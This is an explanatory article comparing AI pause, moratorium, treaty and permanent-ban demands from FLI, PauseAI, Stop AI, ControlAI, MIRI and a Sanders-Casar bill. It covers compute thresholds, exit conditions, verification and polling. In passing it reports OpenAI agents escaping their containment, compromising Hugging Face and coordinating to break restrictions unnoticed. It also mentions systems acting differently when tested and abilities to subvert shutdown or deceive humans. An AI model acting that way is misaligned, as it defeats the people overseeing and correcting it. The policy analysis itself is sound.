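# What AI pause activists demand: moratoria, conditional pauses, treaties and permanent bans

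## The parts of a demand to stop AI development

AI pause activists campaign for a halt to some or all work on more powerful artificial intelligence. Their cause first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. The companies did not stop, and other groups took up the cause. By the autumn of 2026, two members of the US Congress had announced a bill against superintelligent AI. That October, activists walked out across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

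The campaigners agree that AI companies are in a race and that the race should stop, but they differ in what else they want. One group asks a handful of chief executives for a public promise, while another wants every member state of the United Nations to sign a treaty. Comparing such demands takes some knowledge of how companies build AI systems.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and several demands still use it as a point of comparison, although newer models surpassed it long ago.

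Developing a language model begins with training. Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and feed it a huge body of text. At each step the network predicts how a passage continues, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After an enormous number of these steps, the network can write, translate and answer questions.

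The company then trains the model further, using smaller sets of chosen examples and tasks that a program or a person can score. This training is meant to make the model follow instructions, work through long problems, operate software and refuse some requests. After training, the company runs the finished model for customers or its own staff. Running a model also takes many chips, but it normally doesn't change the parameters.

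A halt can apply to any of these stages, and the effects differ considerably. If governments forbid only new training, people keep the models they already have. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that every model then in use would have stayed legal under the 2023 letter's proposal. If governments forbid only the release of new models, a company may still build one and use it internally.

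Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies, and it is called a compute cap if the rule forbids training above that amount. Two of the groups below set a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take less than 12 days. Campaigners like measuring compute because a training run of that size requires a great many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. The measure's weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

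### AGI, superintelligence and AI that builds AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as AI that outperforms humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Stop AI, a civil-resistance group that wants a permanent ban, sets a higher bar, requiring AI to be more intelligent and more productive than any one human in every domain. Superintelligence is more capable still, and FLI defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

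These differences would matter a great deal in a statute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Matching people is closer to what others call AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill, and the company's president said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A court could plausibly find that the bill's definition covers a model already on sale, but it would have a harder time finding that FLI's does.

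Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The fear is that each generation could build the next one faster than people could. This worry was mostly theoretical until 2026, when it became practical. In June, Anthropic argued that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase, and that the world had no tools to control the pace of the acceleration if it kept compounding, according to Fortune (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

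Stopping before a dangerous system exists requires some time between the first warning signs and the system itself. Automated research would shorten that time, perhaps by a lot. There was also an actual loss of control over the summer, on a small scale, when OpenAI's agents got out of the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work in response. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing afterwards that no lab had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

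The employees who signed in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of "pacing", but they did not ask for a halt. "Pacing" is the industry's word for slowing capability gains without stopping training.

### The worry the campaigners share

The demands rest on a common set of fears. Companies might build systems more capable than people and then be unable to correct them or switch them off, which many campaigners think could end in human extinction. Even if people kept control of AI, that control might belong to a few firms or one government. And AI that does most work as well as people could take most people's jobs. A single 2026 PauseAI campaign covers job loss, loss of control and extinction. Stop AI puts extinction first, while Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the danger to human life alongside stolen work, lost jobs, climate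 damage and surveillance. A group's main fear affects what would satisfy it. People who fear extinction tend to ask for proof of safety, while people who fear for their livelihoods have reason to ask for a law or a share of the gains.

### Five questions every demand has to answer

Anyone who calls for a halt to AI development has to decide what must stop, who must stop, what triggers the halt, what ends it, and how others will check and enforce it.

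Most groups want to stop the training of new general models, but some want much more. Stop AI also wants governments to destroy existing models at or above the level of GPT-4. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs (Scher, 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*). Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed stopping the building and upgrading of AI data centers, which would slow training indirectly. PauseAI (2024), by contrast, exempts narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

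Demands differ on who must stop, from a few companies to the whole world. The campaign Stop the AI Race addresses the heads of the major labs. Sanders and Casar would bind every person and company under US law. PauseAI wants all UN member states to sign a treaty, but it also wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act now without waiting for one. A halt by one country or company alone is a unilateral pause. PauseAI wants a treaty as well because, it argues, no country or company can be expected to give up its competitive advantage for long while others keep training.

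A "trigger" can be either the event that starts the halt or the feature that brings a particular model under the rule. In the first sense, FLI's 2023 letter called for the halt to start "immediately", while Stop the AI Race asks for a conditional pause. In the wording that Sloan quotes from a march in San Francisco, it asks each lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. In the second sense, PauseAI's proposal covers any model that has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4 in capability.

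The exit condition of a halt has to specify what must be true before work resumes and who decides whether it is true. The 2023 letter set a time period. FLI's later statement, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably. It names nobody to judge either condition. This is an until-safe pause, which has no fixed end date and lasts until someone has shown that the technology is safe and, in some versions, that the public consents to it. Stop AI offers no exit condition because, it argues, no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe forever.

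Verification is how the parties find out whether everyone has stopped, and enforcement is what happens to those who have not. The 2023 letter asked for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how verification would work, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. PauseAI lists verification methods, including chip tracking, energy monitoring, data center inspections and incentives for whistleblowers. Sanders and Casar are more specific about punishment, proposing up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, for companies.

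The parts of a demand depend on one another. A conditional pause needs good verification from its first day, since no company will stop until it can see its rivals stopping. A six-month pause can work with weaker checks because it gives cheaters little time to benefit. A permanent ban doesn't need a test for when development is safe to resume, but it has to remain effective for decades as chips get cheaper and methods improve. PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, and any halt that lasts until then has to deal with that.

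The table breaks down the main demands by these five questions. It includes those of ControlAI, a London-based campaign group whose plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

| Demand and date | What must stop | Who must stop | What triggers the halt | What ends it | Checks and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Everyone | Immediate | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in | None specified |
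| PauseAI proposal, October 2024 | General models beyond GPT-4 | All UN member states | Size, compute or expected capability | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | International agency, chip tracking, inspections |
| Stop AI proposal, public by September 2025 | General-purpose AI at GPT-4's level or above | AI companies, in the US first | Immediate, starting at 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing | Hardware tracking, federal agency |
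| Stop the AI Race, 2026 | Frontier model development | Every major lab | A credible pause by all the others | Not in the pledge | The others' pause must be "credible" |
| ControlAI plan, 2024 | Superintelligence | All countries | Immediate | Planned to hold for 20 years | Licences tied to compute |
| MIRI treaty proposal, August 2025 | Large training runs and some research | Countries, by treaty | Scale of training | Ability to build superintelligence safely | International monitoring body |
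| Freeze AI coalition, October 2026 | AI development | AI companies, through Congress | Immediate | Guardrails from the public and Congress | Left to Congress |
| Sanders and Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence; for a time, advanced AI | Everyone under US law | Enactment | Ban: nothing. Pause: a working regulator with rules | New federal agency, prison, dissolution |

The Freeze AI row is the least settled. Organisers of a local event at MIT described the demand in *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026) as a pause until there is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. That is more concrete than the slogan, but it is one local group's wording.

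### Pause, moratorium, freeze, ban, treaty

The same demand can go by several of these names, although people often rank them from mild to severe. When FLI released its statement on 22 October 2025, the headline of Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) called it a pause, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) called it a ban. The statement itself uses the word "prohibition". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* uses "freeze", "moratorium" and "pause" for a single bill.

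The terms for ending a halt describe a demand better than its label does. A pause, or moratorium (the more legal term), ends on a set date or when a condition is met, while a permanent ban has no provision for ending. The difference can be small, because a pause that lasts until AI is shown to be safe may never end. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train the systems covered by its pause. It disagrees with Stop AI about whether safety could ever be shown, and therefore about whether a halt should include a provision for ending.

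The word "freeze" recalls the defense analyst Randall Forsberg's 1980 call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop all further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, credits much of the call's popular success to the fact that it was simple and applied to both countries. The coalition behind the 2026 walkout invokes the nuclear freeze movement, but the protesters KQED described were addressing one country's legislature. The word "freeze" alone does not specify whether Chinese companies would also have to stop.

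Unlike these, a treaty is a way of binding countries, and it could bind them to a pause, a slowdown or a permanent ban. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) asks the German government to seek an international agreement that would pause the most powerful systems until governments can ensure safety and democratic control. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a statement led by online video creators, calls for international agreements on a global slowdown. National laws and company pledges are also ways to commit to a halt, and a single treaty, law or pledge can include more than one kind. The Sanders-Casar bill, for example, would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI, and direct the US government to seek international agreements against superintelligence everywhere else.

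## Pauses that end: fixed terms and proof of safety

The simplest way to limit a pause is to set an end date. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the first demand to reach a wide public, roughly did this. Its signatories, now 31,810, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

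### Six months in 2023

FLI wanted the labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside auditors would check compliance. Meanwhile, policymakers would set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research.

Nine days after the letter's date, FLI conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that all of this work would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months. It mainly hoped that companies racing each other would use the pause to coordinate, and that the demand itself would build political will. The short pause also let FLI tell people worried about foreign competitors that six months was too little time for those competitors to catch up.

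Under the letter's terms, a company could have resumed training after six months even if no protocols were in place. The words "at least" allowed for an extension, but FLI did not name anyone to decide on one. The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems only when they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. This principle could have served as a test for ending the pause, but in 2023 it was only part of the argument for starting one. Later campaigners made it the condition for ending a pause.

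FLI's own precedent also fits a pause that ends on a condition better than one that ends on a date. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, over possible safety hazards. They resumed because leading scientists and government experts at the 1975 Asilomar conference had prohibited certain experiments and agreed on rules under which others could go ahead.

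No lab paused in 2023, but the letter added to a burst of political activity. Within the same week, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, more than a month after FLI's proposed six-month pause would have ended. All 28 countries attending signed a declaration acknowledging the risks, including problems of control, but they did not agree on a binding treaty, according to PauseAI's history of the summits.

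### Twenty years

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, asks for a much longer pause. Its three phases are meant to solve the problem of extinction risk "for at least 20 years". In the first, countries pass laws and set up institutions that stop anyone from building superintelligence. In the second, international bodies keep those controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or rogue developers. In the third, scientists work out how to build transformative AI that people can control.

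The 20 years are a target for how long the controls should hold, not an expiry date. ControlAI's summary of the plan contains no provision for lifting the controls when the 20 years end. It proposes a research programme that might make lifting them reasonable, including a "metrology of intelligence", a science of measuring how capable an AI system is. It is sensible to want this before lifting the controls, because an inspector who can't measure a system's abilities can't say much about its safety.

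Twenty years is long even among people who want to delay superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan with four colleagues in July 2026 that would spread development over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). ControlAI, by contrast, wants to prohibit superintelligence itself.

### PauseAI's proposal, clause by clause

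PauseAI wants a pause with no fixed term. The 9 October 2024 version of its proposal calls for a halt to training systems beyond GPT-4's level until developers can make them safe and governments can keep them "under democratic control". PauseAI revised the text in February 2025 and again in April 2026.

The proposal begins with an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would have to approve every new training run for models above a certain size, and PauseAI suggests one billion parameters as an example. That is smaller than OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion in 2019, so universities and small companies would have to apply as well as the large labs.

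A much stricter rule would bar anyone from training a general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety "can be guaranteed", and the agency would supervise the training of any that qualified. In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI dropped the comparison with GPT-4 and used criteria that included an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The threshold hardly changed, because GPT-4 had scored about 86%.

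PauseAI exempts narrow systems from its rule about guarantees but not from its rule about size. On a literal reading, a hospital's image model with several billion parameters would not need a guarantee but might still need the agency's approval.

Even with permission to train a model, a company could release it only if independent testers found no dangerous capabilities. Their tests would include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model cause harm. PauseAI expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change as models improve, and warns that relying entirely on such tests "is not enough".

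The last clause sets a political condition. PauseAI would allow even a safe and controllable superintelligence only under strong democratic control, because no single company or country should hold that much power. The 2024 text does not explain how this control would work. The April 2026 version goes further and would let a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one. The coalition could also object to the instructions the system receives or the values its makers instil in it.

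The charter of PauseAI's international organisation (PauseAI, 2026) sets a different condition for ending the pause. It calls for a pause "until binding international safety standards are in place" and says that PauseAI is not asking for development to stop permanently. Governments can write standards whenever they agree on them, but a guarantee of safety depends on a scientific discovery that may not come. A treaty with moderately demanding standards would therefore meet the charter's condition but not the proposal's. PauseAI could reply that adequate standards would have to include the guarantee, but the charter doesn't say so explicitly.

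Some of this looseness is deliberate. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI's goal is to prevent catastrophe and that the pause is a means to that end. They would back a better means if one appeared, but they argue that a movement needs one clear demand and can't rally behind a hedged portfolio of policies. That is a fair point about campaigning, but it means somebody else will have to draft the conditions for ending a pause.

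### Scientific consensus and public consent

In October 2025, FLI issued a new demand with conditions instead of a fixed term. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus about safety and public buy-in. More than 134,000 people have signed.

Read strictly, the statement's phrase "not lifted before" means that the prohibition must stay until both conditions are met, but it doesn't require anyone to lift the prohibition then. A government could accept that scientists and the public were satisfied and still keep the prohibition for other reasons.

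The signatories also disagree about how much safety they are asking for. Stuart Russell spoke of "adequate safety measures", which is how people talk about aircraft or medicines. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers to sign, wants scientists to find out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a standard that hardly any technology meets. The actor Stephen Fry thought there was no need to pursue superintelligence, since by definition people could neither understand nor control it. Someone who believes that would not expect the statement's conditions to be met. Hardin includes all three views in FLI's announcement. The broad wording probably helped to bring together signatories who ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, but it would become a problem if somebody claimed the conditions had been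 met.

It is unclear which public would have to buy in. The statement applies to everyone, and superintelligence built in one country would affect people everywhere else, but FLI's evidence that buy-in is lacking comes from a poll of Americans. A world referendum is hard to imagine. Votes in national parliaments are more practical, though they would give people in undemocratic countries little say.

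### The freeze of October 2026

"Freeze AI Now", the slogan of the walkout on 20 October 2026, contains neither a date nor a condition. The campaign group Irreplaceable adds that the people, rather than the chief executives of big technology companies, should determine the future of AI. That statement does not specify what the people would have to decide before work could resume. Students in Boston called for a national freeze and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). KQED summarised the nationwide protest as a call for a freeze on "rapid" development and for more thoughtful regulation by Congress.

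The organisers at MIT come closest to setting a condition for ending the pause, which they wanted to last until there is a plan for safety, oversight and shared benefits. A plan is much easier to produce than a guarantee, and Congress could adopt one in a single session. The partner organisations might not all accept that as the end. They include National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race, and a safety plan that satisfied Stop the AI Race could do nothing for nurses' jobs or the climate.

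### What could count as a guarantee

One of the more specific proposals for proof of safety comes from a group of scientists from China and the West. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the product of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), puts the burden of proof on developers. A developer would have to show convincingly that its system will not cross certain red lines. The evidence could take very different forms, such as rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

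An evaluation tests how a system behaves, and a clean result supports only a limited conclusion. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a dangerous failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean trials would leave open a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, and showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean trials. The result would also hold only if the trials resembled real use, and a system that could tell it was being tested might behave differently in real use.

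A mathematical proof does not depend on sampling, but it requires an exact statement of the claim. Programmers can state precisely that a program never writes outside its allotted memory. Nobody has an equally precise statement of "this system will not harm people", so a proof would have to cover something narrower. That favours red lines, because a developer is more likely to prove that a system can't do one specified thing than that it is safe in general.

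Another difficulty for PauseAI is that the safety guarantee it demands has to come before training, but testers can only evaluate a system that already exists. The agency would have to rely on theory, on smaller models, or on what it learned while supervising the training run. Smaller models are probably the most practical option, but the worry about frontier training is that large models may do things smaller ones did not.

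A certificate for one system would also be little evidence that the next one is safe, since another developer might build it with less care. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory raises a version of this problem in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. It observes that many alignment projects seem to assume defensive uses of AI will beat offensive ones, and that researchers have done little to test this. If the assumption is false, one bad system could still endanger a world with many certified ones.

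### Who would certify it, and who could block it

Campaigners have proposed different bodies to judge safety. The 2023 letter relied on independent outside experts, and PauseAI relies on an international agency. FLI's 2025 statement depends on the scientific community as a whole, which has no procedure for voting. Under the treaty that the Existential Risk Observatory describes, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee large projects and could pause them if the risks were unacceptable. Work would therefore continue until the institutes objected, whereas under PauseAI's rule it stays stopped until the agency is satisfied.

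How easily a minority could keep the halt in place depends on the safety test as well as on who applies it. In an invented example, a company applies to train a new system, and the agency asks 100 specialists how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe. Sixty answer 0.1%, 30 answer 1% and 10 answer 20%.

| Test | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of safety | Refused | All 100 see some risk |
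| Consensus: 90% of specialists put the risk at 1% or less | Allowed | Exactly 90 do |
| Consensus: 95% of specialists put the risk at 1% or less | Refused | The ten sceptics are enough to block it |
| Risk limit of 1%, using the median answer | Allowed | The median is 0.1% |
| Risk limit of 1%, using the average answer | Refused | The average is 2.36% |

The same 100 opinions produce three refusals and two approvals. A rule that requires a guarantee would lead to refusal even without the sceptics, because the optimists' estimate of 0.1% is already too high. Under a consensus rule, the result depends on the share required and on who counts as a specialist, so both sides would have good reason to fight over the membership list.

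One advantage of a numerical limit is that new evidence can change whether a system meets it. The ten sceptics contribute 2 of the 2.36 percentage points in the average. If new research lowered their estimate from 20% to 5%, the average would fall to 0.86% and the company could go ahead, although the sceptics would still think the system too dangerous. The weakness is that the estimates are opinions, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, as engineers do for aircraft parts. Risk also adds up across systems when the limit applies to each one separately. Ten systems with independent 1% risks have a combined risk of about 9.6%.

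Neither PauseAI's 2024 proposal nor FLI's statement specifies an acceptable probability of extinction. This is understandable, since few campaigners would want to name one publicly. Without a figure, "safe" could mean anything from Russell's adequate measures to Bengio's systems that are incapable of harm.

Voting rules could give a very small group a veto over lifting a pause, whatever the experts thought. Under the draft treaty outlined in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a council that includes the United States and China governs by unanimous consensus. Any member may veto decisions of the technical body that updates the limits on training, so one government could stop the others from relaxing the rules. The technical body's director-general can change key limits in an emergency, but only for up to thirty days without the council's approval. PauseAI has a less strict voting threshold but would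 allow more grounds for objecting, because its coalition could block a system even if everyone agreed it was safe. In February 2025 it also asked for a treaty-making process that no single country could veto. These provisions would make the halt easier to start than to end. That is reasonable for people who fear extinction, because they regard lifting a pause wrongly as far worse than keeping it too long.

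### If nobody can solve alignment

PauseAI would never let training resume if alignment turned out to be unsolvable, but nobody may ever find out whether it is. Even after thirty years of failed research, the problem might be unsolvable or just hard. PauseAI's proposal sets no deadline for the research and gives nobody the job of declaring it hopeless, so the pause would continue until someone found a solution. In practice, this could be much like a permanent ban, except that a discovery could still end it. PauseAI says it isn't asking for a permanent stop, but it can't guarantee that the pause it intends to be temporary would ever end.

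Some critics fear a very long halt. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers that risk low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do them so much good. Her argument is stronger if later generations can change the test, for instance by replacing a guarantee of safety with a tolerable level of risk, than if the treaty requires unanimity for any change.

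### What the polls asked

Campaigners often cite polls to show that the public supports them. Two recent American polls both have a headline figure of 64%, but they measured different things.

FLI released its poll with the 2025 statement. According to FLI's summary, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This directly supports pausing superintelligence until the first of FLI's two exit conditions is met. It supports PauseAI's proposal less strongly, because that proposal would also stop the training of general systems far short of superintelligence. In the same poll, 73% wanted robust regulation, which a government could provide without stopping development, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, used the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race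 to superintelligence". That goes too far, because the other 95% would include people who had no opinion and people who wanted only modest rules.

The other poll came from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. It interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). When asked about the speed of AI development in the United States, 64% said it was too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

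The poll's published findings include no question about a pause. People who want a permanent ban and people who want companies to slow down a little would both answer "too fast", so that result shows support for slowing down in general but not for any particular demand. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but every group here and most of their opponents share that aim. The poll also has a worrying result for the Freeze AI coalition, which would leave the terms of the freeze to Congress. When asked which party they trusted to handle AI better, 39% of adults said neither.

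PauseAI cites older polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause. Its October 2024 proposal and the April 2026 version give the same range, so it can't reflect anything the public learned about AI in between. If governments used polls to judge whether FLI's second condition had been met, they would need to set the poll question's wording and the required share in advance, because otherwise each side could commission a poll with wording that suited it.

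## Permanent bans on AGI and superintelligence

Most campaigners leave some way for AI development to resume, however narrow. Stop AI does not, and Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would let it resume only for systems short of superintelligence. Supporters of either ban need to explain why it should be permanent rather than very long, and to define the banned systems in terms a court could apply.

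### What Stop AI would ban

Stop AI's written proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4. Governments would shut down all work on such models, destroy the existing ones and disband any company that exists solely to build them. A company with other lines of business would lose only the division that does this work. Governments would also track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and if a company tried to build such models again, they would cut off its supply.

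Stop AI sets the limit at GPT-4 because that model could do tasks in many fields without special programming for each. The group argues that such a system could in principle learn to do AI research and so improve itself. The demand would remove almost every chatbot now in use.

Stop AI wants governments to start by destroying any neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about what GPT-4 took. It expects better methods to make that limit obsolete, so it would lower the limit ten-trillion-fold, to 10¹² FLOP, for everything that uses a neural network. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the lower limit in a thousandth of a second.

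The cap would allow very little innovation in tools that work in a single field, though Stop AI thinks it would allow some. A small network that reads handwritten digits would fit under it. AlexNet, the 2012 program for recognising objects in photographs that started the current boom in neural networks, exceeded it several hundred thousand times over, and most software that reads medical scans probably exceeds it too. The figure may be a mistake. Stop AI compares it with the "80 teraFLOPs" of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. That number is a speed, 80 trillion operations a second, but the cap is a total, which Watson would have used up in about an eightieth of a second.

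Stop AI suggests phasing out the larger systems slowly to keep infrastructure from collapsing, but then prefers a swift phase-out because it considers collapse better than extinction. It would "not necessarily" ban all AI, but a majority of workers in a profession could vote to keep out a tool that was still allowed. It would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, whatever model produced them.

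### The argument for never

Stop AI's main argument is that no experiment can show that a system smarter than people will never want something that leads to human extinction. The group says nobody could turn such a system off, so one failure would be final. It concludes that no evidence could ever justify lifting a ban, and that nobody should ever build the system.

Experiments can't show that an AI system will stay safe forever, because any set of tests covers a limited time, and old results become less relevant if the system keeps learning or rewriting itself. But experiments can't show this for a vaccine or an aircraft either. People accept those because engineers and doctors understand roughly how they work, and because regulators can withdraw a bad one. AI is different only if theory can't fill the gap that experiments leave and a bad system can't be withdrawn.

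Stop AI believes that controlling AGI is impossible, but its theoretical case rests mostly on conviction. It would require every member of a new federal AI agency to share this belief. In a related computer science result from the early 1950s, Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a given way. But a developer only needs a proof about one program, which it can design to make the proof easier. Nobody has produced such a proof for a system smarter than people or shown that one can't exist.

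In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that superintelligent AI would be impossible to withdraw. Unlike a nuclear weapon, he points out, it could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. If he is right, there may well be no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

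The argument is much weaker for lesser systems. In July 2026 more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. People recovered from that serious failure, as they have from more than three years of smaller failures by models at GPT-4's level. Stop AI could reply that a general model might automate AI research and reach superintelligence before anyone reacted. That possibility is much less speculative than it was in 2023, now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. But it is a reason to stop somewhere below the point where AI can do the research alone, and GPT-4 was far below that point.

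Even if both premises hold for superintelligence, they justify a permanent ban only if the standard is certainty that it is safe. Browne recalls that some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead, accepting less than certainty about a risk that was as irreversible as any could be. Browne objects that scientists can offer no comparable reassurance about AI and see no technical means of controlling it. That could change, and he accordingly signed FLI's 2025 statement, which allows for an end to the prohibition.

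A more practical argument for permanence is that an exit condition gives companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars a strong incentive to press officials for a ruling that they have met it. Nobody could reverse a wrong ruling afterward. Stop AI's test of belief for officials would prevent such a ruling, but it would also prevent the agency from recognizing a real solution. A legislature can repeal any law, so in practice a "permanent" ban means that people who want to lift it must win a vote instead of passing a technical test.

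Some of Stop AI's reasons for a permanent ban would still apply if AGI were proven safe. It wants human thought to stay "at the forefront of intelligence", and it expects AGI to take most jobs and threaten democracy. These reasons make a more consistent case for permanence than its argument about experiments does, but only for people who share its view of what human life should be like and would give up the benefits of AGI for ever.

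### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. A draft of his data center bill dated 24 March (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes a softer demand, FLI's 2025 statement, including its conditions for lifting a ban. The bill he and Casar announced on 3 September would ban superintelligence without any such conditions.

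In the summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September, superintelligence included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. They released the bill's text on 23 September. Its definition is narrower, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

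The other part of the definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The earlier summary's example was overthrowing or undermining the US government. Meeting either part makes a system illegal.

The temporary pause applies to "advanced AI", which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

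This exit condition is administrative and doesn't require anyone to solve alignment, although the department could write demanding rules. A president who favoured the industry could fill the posts quickly and approve lenient rules, while one who wanted a longer pause could leave some posts empty, since the department has to be fully staffed before the pause can end.

The department would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of AI experts. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. It is less clear whether such abilities would also make a system illegal. According to the sponsors' press release, the bill would ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands. Roll Call reports that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor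 characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign listed in the summary.

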